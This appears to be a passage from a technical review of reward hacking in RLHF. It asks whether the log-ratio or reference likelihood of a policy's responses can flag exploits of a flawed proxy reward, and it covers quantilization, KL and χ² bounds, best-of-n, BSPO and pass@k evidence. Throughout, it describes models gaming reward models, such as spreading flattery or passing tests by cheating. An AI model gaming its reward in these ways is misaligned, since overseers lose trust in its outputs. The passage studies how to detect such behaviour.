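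*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. Carey treats the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part isn't too negative on average in human demonstrations. If the proxy can overrate actions by any amount but underrate them only by a limited amount, a quantilizer has the best worst-case performance. If only overrating is limited, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, a quantilizer has no guarantee, because large hidden benefits in some demonstrations can cancel large hidden harms in others, and selecting by proxy reward may keep the harms. A bound on squared error rules out this cancellation, because squares are never negative.

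Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Quantilizers did better than agents that optimised the flawed reward directly, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, making a one-legged robot hop. The guarantee applied to a pinball game, where quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, but not to the hopping task.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

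Instead of a small squared error, Laidlaw and colleagues assume only the positive correlation under the reference policy, ρ, that their definition of a proxy requires. Measuring each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ]

The proof splits a proxy with correlation ρ into a part that follows the true reward and a part that doesn't. Moving a distance of √χ² can increase the second part by at most that distance. If the proxy gain exceeds what the second part can account for, the rest must come from the true reward.

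For agents that act over many steps, the theorem uses a divergence over the states and actions that a policy reaches. For a chatbot answering a single prompt, this reduces to the χ² divergence between the two distributions of responses.

Liu, Sun and Zheng tightened the bound by subtracting the square of the proxy gain from χ² and changing the first term to match. The table below applies both versions to best-of-n sampling with a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy rewards. The last column gives the true gain if the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal, which is one of many possibilities with that correlation.

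| n | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Sharper guarantee | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 2.07 | −0.34 | −0.33 | 1.66 |

By n = 32 the theorem no longer rules out a loss in true reward, but in the jointly normal case the true reward is still rising steadily. A large χ² divergence therefore means only that the reference samples can no longer show that the proxy is reliable, not that the proxy has failed.

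Laidlaw and colleagues also optimised flawed proxies without restraint in five settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and RLHF. The policies that hacked their rewards usually did so through behaviour that was very unlikely under the reference policy and had high proxy reward but low true reward. This supports the marker more directly than the theorem does, but they compared this behaviour with the reference policy's ordinary behaviour, not with unlikely behaviour that was good.

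Penalising χ² divergence did slightly better than the usual KL penalty in their RLHF experiment, but having either penalty mattered much more than which one it was. The median gold reward over five runs was 16.94 with the χ² penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 9.16 with no penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation among the KL runs (0.27).

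### Rare responses with extreme scores

Because KL divergence is an average, a policy can keep it low by exploiting the reward model only rarely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an average proxy reward as high as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, so extreme scores are rare but not negligible. If the true reward isn't heavy-tailed, such a policy's average true reward is no better than the reference policy's in the limit as the KL divergence goes to zero.

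The proof constructs the policy by picking a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses add at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the log of the ratio between their new and original total probabilities. As t increases, this log-ratio grows, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

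For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and let c = 10. Both policies in the table below raise the average proxy reward by at least about 10.

| Score threshold | Reference probability of exceeding it | Optimised probability | Log-ratio of these responses | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 16.1 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
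| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 29.9 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

As the exploits become rarer and more extreme, the KL divergence falls towards zero while the log-ratio of each exploit rises. Someone watching the KL divergence during training would conclude that the policy had barely changed, even though in the first case one response in a hundred has a log-ratio of 16.1 and the rest have log-ratios close to zero. In this construction, a per-response marker would perfectly separate exploits from other responses, provided the scored sample included an exploit.

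Reference log-likelihood alone might not separate exploits from ordinary responses. The whole group of high-scoring responses has a probability of one in a billion, which corresponds to about 21 nats. The summed log-likelihoods of ordinary answers to the question about Broadway actors had a standard deviation of more than 1,000, so an exploit could easily fall in the middle of their range. The log-ratio works better here because the construction leaves the probabilities of all other responses almost unchanged, but real training also shifts style and wording, which adds noise.

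Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, an open model with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, and so light-tailed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

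Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that maximized Starling's score. The best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward, far less than other policies could gain at the same KL divergence. The search didn't cover every possible sequence, so others might increase average reward more for the same KL divergence. Rewards with a fixed maximum, such as pass or fail on a set of tests, cannot have heavy tails.

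The light tails are hard to reconcile with the overoptimisation seen in experiments. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. But Gao and colleagues had found that gold reward peaks and then falls. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality, so that pushing a response towards high error also makes it worse. If so, ordinary overoptimisation doesn't require extremely high scores, and the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

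### How accurate reward models are outside their training data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of whether reward models get worse on unlikely text. The team used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimised Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, against the proxies.

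To decide which responses were unfamiliar to a proxy reward model, researchers estimated how likely each token was under the distribution of the model's training responses. They gave the model a second output that predicts the next token, and trained it on the responses in the comparison data. They call a token supported if its probability under that distribution, given the text before it, is greater than zero. A response is unsupported if it contains even one unsupported token.

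A neural network almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the researchers used a threshold of 0.0001. Training worked about equally well with thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.000001. The policy improved more slowly at 0.001, possibly because the method rejected acceptable tokens, and at 0.0000001, possibly because the method let unfamiliar ones through.

Looking at the least likely token partly avoids the problem of sets and single responses. Given the beginning of a response, the probability of the next token is the total probability of every response that continues with that token, so a token probability of 0.0001 describes a large set of responses. This approach also avoids the dilution that comes with averaging, but an unusual name can make a good response count as unsupported.

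The researchers collected all the responses generated during a training run and sorted them into supported and unsupported. They paired each one with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy preferred the same response as the gold model. It did so for 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data. For unsupported responses the figure was 58.10%. The share of unsupported responses also grew as training went on. The run was one of three with different random seeds, and the gap was smaller in the others:

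| Run | Accuracy on supported responses | Accuracy on unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

This is good evidence that reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar text. It is weaker evidence that low likelihood marks individual exploits, because the proxy's 58% accuracy on unsupported responses is still above chance. If supported and unsupported responses were equally common, flagging every unsupported response in the first run would catch 63% of the proxy's mistakes and also flag 43% of its correct judgements, for an AUROC of about 60%. These mistakes include cases where the proxy underrated the newer response. But training raises proxy reward, so the proxy probably preferred the newer response in most pairs. To the extent that it did, 58% accuracy means that most unsupported responses were better than the initial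 model's, and flagging them would have produced false positives.

Other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Unsupported responses were more common late in training, when there had been more time for optimisation to exploit the proxy's weaknesses. Longer responses are also more likely to include an unsupported token, and responses grew to nearly the maximum length under standard reinforcement learning. Comparing responses of similar length from the same stage of training would show how much of the gap remains.

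Dai and colleagues used the same test of support in a training method called behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO). During reinforcement learning, a second network estimates how much reward the policy can expect from each point in a response. BSPO sets this estimate to a very low value after any unsupported token and leaves the other estimates unchanged, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. The gold reward rose throughout training with all three sizes of proxy model. Most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and groups of reward models, eventually overoptimised.

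The team also tested BSPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on an existing preference dataset, using GPT-4o in place of human judges. After 158 training steps, BSPO's responses beat the initial model's 61.5% of the time. The figure was 46.8% for reinforcement learning without a penalty and 51.8% for a method that takes the lowest score from several reward models. BSPO relies on the reward model being accurate on familiar text, so it does not protect against exploits made entirely of supported tokens.

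All these experiments compared responses with the reward model's training data, whereas the marker uses their likelihood under the reference policy, the model from which optimisation starts. The two measures can disagree, for example when the comparison data include answers from stronger models. A good answer may then resemble the training data and still be very unlikely under the reference policy. BSPO kept improving the gold reward at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to overoptimise. A policy can evidently move far from the reference policy while still producing text that the reward model can score reliably.

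## What the log-ratio adds to the reward score

Optimisation raises the probability of responses with high proxy rewards, so the log-ratio might add no information beyond the proxy reward. Under ideal optimisation, it adds none for comparing responses to the same prompt.

### The optimum of the KL-penalised objective

For a single prompt x, the standard RLHF objective is

Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

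*Learning When to Think* (2026) finds the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the rule that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x, y) − β [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Both β and λ are the same for every response, so the log-ratio must equal r/β plus a constant. Choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to one gives

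π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over reference samples. No other policy does as well. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is fixed, and the divergence is zero only when π is π*.

Taking logarithms gives the log-ratio at the optimum:

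log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The right-hand side depends on the response only through its proxy reward, so an exploit and a genuine improvement that answer the same prompt and have the same proxy reward also have the same log-ratio.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 0.2. Z is then about 1.16.

| | Ordinary answer | Better answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
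| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference probability | 0.9989 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| Reference log-likelihood | −0.001 | −6.9 | −9.2 |
| Optimised probability | 0.8595 | 0.1277 | 0.0128 |
| Log-ratio | −0.15 | 4.85 | 4.85 |

Optimisation has made the better answer and the exploit each about 128 times as likely, so the log-ratio can't tell them apart.

For two responses to the same prompt, log Z cancels, so the difference between their log-ratios equals the difference between their rewards divided by β. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses this relation to compare training methods. When β is small, a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in log-ratio. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as common. At that value, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher has a log-ratio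 100 nats higher.

The log-ratio also depends on Z, which varies by prompt and is larger when high scores are common under the reference policy. With pass-or-fail rewards and a small β, the log-ratio of every passing response is close to −log p, where p is the reference policy's chance of passing. A single threshold applied across many prompts would therefore flag passing responses to the hardest prompts, whether they are genuine solutions or reward hacks.

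### The same calculation for best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling has no β, but its log-ratio also depends only on the reward. Let F be the share of reference samples that score below response y. To be selected, y has to be one of the n draws, and the other n − 1 draws all have to score lower. If there are no ties and the chance of drawing y twice is negligible, this happens with probability n · π_ref(y|x) · Fⁿ⁻¹. The log-ratio is therefore

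log n + (n − 1) log F

The second term is never positive, which gives the limit of log n again. For best-of-16 this is 2.77 nats, for exploits and improvements alike:

| Share of reference samples scoring lower | Log-ratio under best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| 50% | −7.62 |
| 90% | 1.19 |
| 99% | 2.62 |
| 99.99% | 2.77 |

The log-ratio hardly changes among the highest-scoring responses. A response that scores far above anything else the reference policy writes has almost the same log-ratio as one that barely makes the top 1%. The reward score would at least show that the first response was an outlier.

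The average of this log-ratio should equal the KL divergence. The winner's F is at most u only if all n draws have F at most u, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's F therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its log averages −1/n. Substituting this average into the log-ratio gives log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats for n = 16. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) obtains the same value by integrating the log-ratio directly. Nine in ten best-of-16 winners have a log-ratio between 0.61 and 2.77.

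The KL formula is exact only under the assumptions above. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general it is an upper bound. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. If no response has a reference probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula works well for long responses, which usually have very low individual probabilities.

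The conclusion still holds for pass-or-fail rewards, even though they violate the no-ties assumption. If best-of-n picks at random among the passing draws, every passing response has a log-ratio of log[ (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p ], where p is the pass rate. With p = 10% and n = 16, the log-ratio is 2.10 nats whether the program is correct or passes by cheating the tests.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out when best-of-n and the KL-penalised optimum are the same policy. For continuous rewards without ties, this happens only when log F increases linearly with the reward up to some maximum. With other reward distributions, the two methods assign different log-ratios, but both rank responses to a prompt by proxy reward.

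Softer selection rules behave the same way. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a version that draws n candidates and picks one at random, favouring those with higher proxy rewards. Its log-ratio also rises with the proxy reward and depends on nothing else about the response. A procedure that uses only the candidates' rewards cannot distinguish an exploit from an improvement with the same reward.

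### A high log-ratio means a high reward

At these optima, the log-ratio ranks responses to the same prompt in the same order as the proxy reward. If those responses all have equal rewards, their log-ratios are tied and the log-ratio's AUROC is exactly 50%. If their rewards differ, its AUROC equals that of the proxy reward. That AUROC may be well above 50% if exploits tend to score higher than genuine improvements, but the reward model alone would give the same result. A fair test of the log-ratio should therefore also report how well the proxy reward does on the same responses.

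In the construction by Kwa and colleagues, the log-ratio separated exploits perfectly from other responses. The reward score would have separated them just as well, because the exploits were the responses above a very high reward threshold.

### What reference likelihood adds

Reference log-likelihood isn't redundant with the reward in this way, because two responses with the same reward can have very different reference probabilities. In the three-response example, the exploit is a tenth as likely as the better answer both before and after optimisation. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, for any β, responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities at the optimum. Reference log-likelihood can therefore provide information that the reward score lacks, although wording and length also affect it.

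An unlikely exploit can overtake an ordinary answer only by scoring higher. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the point at which two responses become equally likely:

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [ log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) ]

In their simulation, one response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference should switch at a β of about 0.13. The optimised policy favoured the likelier response at β = 0.15 and the higher-scoring one at β = 0.10.

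Suppose an exploit is 30 nats less likely than an ordinary answer under the reference policy. To become equally common after training, it needs 3 more points of reward at β = 0.1, but only 0.3 more at β = 0.01. With a weak KL penalty, an exploit can therefore become the dominant response with a reward advantage too small to look suspicious, while its reference likelihood remains very low. A better answer with the same reward advantage and reference likelihood would also become dominant, so the reference likelihood doesn't necessarily distinguish the two.

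### Why trained policies depart from the formula

A trained language model only approximates π*. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring it closer to π*, but usually stops before reaching it. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that sampling from π* exactly is impractical, because choosing even one token would require summing over every possible continuation.

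Training can progress further on some responses than on others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that responses with mediocre rewards can attract probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Such a response may have a much higher log-ratio than its reward justifies, even though it doesn't exploit any error in the reward model.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a language model uses the same weights for all of them. If training rewards flattery in answers about poetry, flattery may also become more common in answers about kettles, even if the reward model doesn't reward it there. The log-ratio on the kettle prompt then partly reflects rewards from other prompts.

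Length can have a similar effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data and fitted a straight line to predict each summary's log-ratio from its length. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when training kept the model closer to the reference policy. The researchers suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features.

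These models did not have a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, treating β times the log-ratio as the reward. A DPO model's log-ratio is proportional to this implicit reward by definition, even before training finishes. Comparing the two would reveal nothing, so finding samples where the log-ratio departs from the reward requires an independent reward score.

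According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a network lacks the capacity to represent the ideal policy, the usual KL objective pushes it to concentrate on some valid outputs instead of covering them all. Those outputs then have higher log-ratios than others with the same reward. A loss of variety doesn't prove that limited capacity is the cause, though, because GX-Chen and colleagues show that π* itself often puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer.

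The difference between a trained model and best-of-n sampling can also vary by prompt. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared an image generator trained by reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling from the original model. Overall, the best of about 8 original images, chosen by a perfect judge, matched one image from the trained model. On prompts that specified object positions, even the best of 32 fell short. Because no single n describes such a model, a log-ratio above log n for some chosen n is not a sign of hacking.

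### The gap as a possible marker

If a trained policy departs from the formula, the log-ratio contains something that the reward score does not. The difference for one response is

gap = [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ] − [ r(x, y)/β − log Z(x) ]

which equals log π(y|x) − log π*(y|x). A large positive gap means that training has made the response much more likely than its reward justifies. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the gap is KL(π ‖ π*). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that β times this average is how far the policy falls short of the best possible value of the objective, so a large average gap means that optimisation is far from complete.

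The gap is hard to measure on its own because log Z is hard to estimate. In the three-response example with β lowered to 0.05, log Z is 13.2, and nearly all of Z comes from the two rare responses. A sample of 128 reference responses has an 87% chance of missing both, which would make the estimate of log Z zero. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this problem because log Z cancels.

In the kettle example, the praise had a log-ratio of 39.1 and the explanation 6.6, a difference of 32.5 nats. If β is 0.1 and the praise scores 2 points higher, the higher reward accounts for 20 nats of the difference and leaves 12.5 unexplained. The calculation has to use the β and reward scale from the training run, including any length penalty or normalisation.

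When rewards are bounded, the log-ratio allows a cruder check. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) notes that the ratio between an optimal policy and the reference policy is bounded. The formula for π* implies that the log-ratio can't exceed the range of the rewards divided by β. With pass-or-fail rewards (0 or 1) and β = 0.1, a policy with any log-ratio above 10 nats isn't optimal. At β = 0.001 the limit is 1,000 nats, which is too high to be very useful.

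Even an exact measurement of the gap would miss many exploits. The formula uses the proxy reward, including its errors, so the gap is zero for an exploit that training has promoted exactly as much as its inflated score justifies, like the one in the three-response example. A positive gap is more likely to reveal a habit that has spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded, such as flattery in an answer about kettles. If the reward model gives that answer an ordinary score, the answer isn't itself an exploit, but it might lead an auditor to prompts where flattery earns a high reward.

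No published study appears to have tested this gap as a marker of reward hacking. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) uses its square as a training loss, which pushes the gap towards zero. *IR³* (2026) looks for reward hacking by inferring the objective a trained model has learned, but it scores features rather than individual responses.

*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on individual responses. It scores each answer by how strongly the original policy and the proxy reward disagree about it, without using the trained policy's log-ratio. The researchers collected human feedback on the answers with the most disagreement and used it to refine both the reward model and the policy. This improved alignment on two tasks, even with a biased proxy reward. The result suggests that disagreement helps to choose which answers people should review, but it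 doesn't show what share of the selected answers were exploits.

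## Why better answers are also unlikely under a weaker model

Optimisation is meant to produce good answers that the reference policy seldom gives, so successful optimisation and reward hacking both lower reference likelihood and raise the log-ratio. The marker may therefore show only that optimisation has happened, not whether it helped.

The change of measure that bounds a reward model's error also bounds improvement. If g is the gold reward and SD(g) is its standard deviation among reference samples, then

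E_π[g] − E_ref[g] ≤ SD(g) · √χ²

A policy can't improve much without moving far from the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, any policy that always solves it has a χ² divergence from the reference of at least 1/p − 1, which is 1 if p is one half and 9,999 if p is one in 10,000. When the reference policy is weak, a policy therefore needs a large divergence to succeed, and large divergences also leave room for large errors in the proxy reward.

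### How many flagged responses are exploits

Suppose that of 1,000 high-reward responses, 100 are exploits and 900 are genuine improvements, and that a threshold on reference likelihood flags 80% of the exploits and 30% of the improvements. It would flag 80 exploits and 270 improvements, so only about 23% of the 350 flagged responses would be exploits.

Such a flag could still help people decide what to review first. The 350 flagged responses include 80 exploits, whereas 350 responses chosen at random would include 35 on average, and only 3% of the unflagged responses are exploits. But discarding every flagged response would remove 270 improvements along with the 80 exploits.

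The general rule is

(exploits ÷ improvements, among flagged) = (exploits ÷ improvements, overall) × (hit rate ÷ false-positive rate)

In the example, the ratio of exploits to improvements rises from about 0.11 to about 0.30. A high hit rate isn't enough to raise this ratio, because a marker that flags 99% of exploits and 99% of improvements leaves it unchanged.

The next table also uses invented numbers. It keeps the hit rate at 80% and shows the share of flagged responses that are exploits. The top row could describe a reference policy that already gives good answers fairly often, and the bottom row could describe a weak one on very hard prompts.

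| Improvements flagged | If 1% of responses are exploits | If 10% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 94% |
| 30% | 3% | 23% | 73% |
| 60% | 1% | 13% | 57% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |

In the bottom row, a flagged response is slightly less likely to be an exploit than one picked at random. For most flags to be correct, the false-positive rate must be below 8.9% when 10% of responses are exploits, and below 0.8% when 1% are.

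A stricter threshold can help. In the first example, a threshold that flags 40% of the exploits and only 2% of the improvements would flag 58 responses, 69% of them exploits. This works only if, in practice, few improvements are as unlikely as the least likely exploits.

### Likelihood and ratings of ordinary text

The oldest evidence comes from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 of its text continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of likelihoods. Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a decline the researchers called the likelihood trap. For a prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 was a string of garbled names, one at −86 was a sensible sentence, and one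 at −23 repeated the prompt.

Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's own samples were likely enough to fall into the trap. Among the rest, lower likelihood went with lower ratings because the unlikely texts were gibberish. This pattern seems to favour the marker, but nobody had selected the texts for high reward, so the experiment had no unusually good answers to compare with exploits.

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposed that good text has a log-likelihood close to what is normal for the model. The researchers generated stories and news summaries with several methods, including some that search for the most probable text, and had five people rate each of 200 examples per method and task. They also drew 100 samples per prompt to estimate the model's entropy, which is the average −log p of its own output. The best-rated stories and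 the human-written ones had −log p values clustered around the entropy, and texts within one standard deviation of it had significantly higher ratings. The worst-rated stories were mostly more likely than is normal for the model. A marker that flags only low likelihood would miss these stories, but a two-sided typicality test, which also flags unusually high likelihood, might catch them.

Unlike these two experiments, a newer one involved a policy optimised against a reward model. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained with RLHF. They generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts for each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. For each of the 50,000 responses, they computed its reward, and its log-likelihood under the model before RLHF.

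Across individual responses, the rank correlation between reward and reference log-likelihood was +0.38, so higher-scoring responses tended to be more likely under the reference policy. When the researchers built large batches of responses and compared the batch averages, the correlation was −0.93.

The formula for the optimal policy explains the reversal. It can be rearranged as

log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β = log π*(y|x) + log Z(x)

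Over a large batch of samples from the optimal policy, the average of log π* is close to minus the policy's entropy, which is constant. The average of log Z is also fixed for a given mix of prompts. So if one batch has a higher average reward than another, its average reference log-likelihood must be lower. This holds however reward and likelihood are related for single responses.

A per-sample marker depends on the first correlation, which is mildly encouraging. If high-scoring responses are usually likely ones, an unlikely response with a high score may deserve attention as an exception. However, Tan and colleagues measured quality with the reward model used in training, so they couldn't tell whether those exceptions were exploits or improvements. They also pooled all the prompts and used summed log-likelihoods, so differences in length and subject may account for part of the correlation.

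According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which credits the finding to Zhang and colleagues (2025), human annotators tend to prefer responses that are more likely under a base model, even when the responses are equally correct. In a test of the marker, annotators with this preference would underrate some good but unusual answers. Counting those answers as exploits would make the marker look more accurate than it is.

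### Correct proofs that the model rarely writes

Formal mathematics avoids the problem of biased judges because a computer can check proofs written in a language like Lean. A proof that passes is correct however unlikely it was under the reference policy, so every passing proof that the marker flags is a false positive.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used GRPO to train an open theorem-proving model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, on 9,600 Lean theorems, with 32 attempts at each. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the attempts by their probability under the initial model and checked which correct proofs training had made more probable. Correct proofs that were already likely usually gained probability, but the least likely ones almost never did. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did better than the initial one with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse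 with several hundred.

If ordinary GRPO mostly promotes proofs that were already fairly likely, its improvements should rarely have extreme log-ratios. He and colleagues regarded this preference for likely proofs as a defect and corrected it with an "unlikeliness reward", which reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to 25%, and most for the most probable attempts. They also strengthened the KL penalty and took two optimisation passes over each batch. After these changes, training promoted unlikely correct proofs most often.

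The corrected version also solved more of the 9,600 theorems during training (8,065) than ordinary GRPO did (7,860). The initial model solved 7,707 without any training. A method that deliberately promotes rare correct answers produces more of them that the marker can flag by mistake, so a false-positive rate measured under one training algorithm may not apply to another.

### Whether reinforcement learning leaves the base model's range

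Researchers disagree about how unlikely improvements are under the reference policy, as part of a wider dispute over what reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can do. Some think it mostly makes a model more reliable at giving correct answers it could already give, while others think it can produce new ways of solving problems. Both sides usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The reference policy here is the model before reinforcement learning, which these papers call the base model.

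*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for the first view. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

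Some of those successes could have been lucky guesses, since the automatic check looked only at the final answer and would accept a right number reached by wrong reasoning. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25.

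*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts training as capability expansion if the trained model solves some problem that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts, and as an efficiency improvement if both models can solve a problem but the trained model does so more often. Expansion in this strict sense is hard to show for language models because they give nearly every string some probability. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

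The marker depends on how small a response's probability is under the base model, even if it isn't zero. If the base model solves a problem about once in k attempts, ideal training with pass-or-fail rewards and a weak KL penalty gives a correct answer a log-ratio of about log k. That is 4.9 nats for k = 128 and 6.9 for k = 1,024. If improvements stay in this range, a response with a log-ratio of 30 nats stands out.

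#### Likelihoods of the improved answers

Two measurements of likelihood support the first view. Yue and colleagues took two problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, and drew 16 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter base model and its trained version. They computed the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's responses, so they were among the more likely responses per token.

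In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) found the same pattern on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. They plotted the length-averaged log-likelihood of each response under a 7-billion-parameter base model. Responses from the GRPO-trained version of that model clustered at the top of the likelihood range. A marker that flags low per-token likelihood would flag few of them, although a typicality test might flag some for being too likely.

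Karan and Du also tested whether high likelihood alone could produce the gain. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each response with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)⁴, which favours responses that were already likely and uses no reward. Power sampling raised accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 69.0% for lowering the temperature and 78.5% for GRPO.

The result doesn't carry over to harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried power sampling on AIME problems with two newer base models and found no consistent gain. They then sampled answers from a 4-billion-parameter base model, substituting its trained version's top-ranked token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first. These substitutions made up about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's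 19.3%.

A few tokens therefore account for most of the gain. Looking for the least likely tokens can expose an exploit that averaging hides, but it would also flag the choices that make an answer good.

The experiment also gives a lower limit for the log-ratio of these hybrid responses. The base model ranks another token above each borrowed one, so it gives the borrowed token a probability of at most one half, while the hybrid procedure gives it a probability of one. Each borrowed token therefore adds at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the log-ratio. The other tokens add nothing if scoring uses the same settings as sampling. Responses average 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed, so a typical response has a total log-ratio of at least 170 nats.

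That is far more than the increase in accuracy would suggest. On average, the chance of solving a problem rose by less than a factor of two, or about 0.6 nats. The rest comes from how the solutions are written. Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined 38 successful hybrid responses to problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, and classed three quarters of the textual changes as ordinary differences in wording. The trained model also begins nearly every solution with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model's openings vary.

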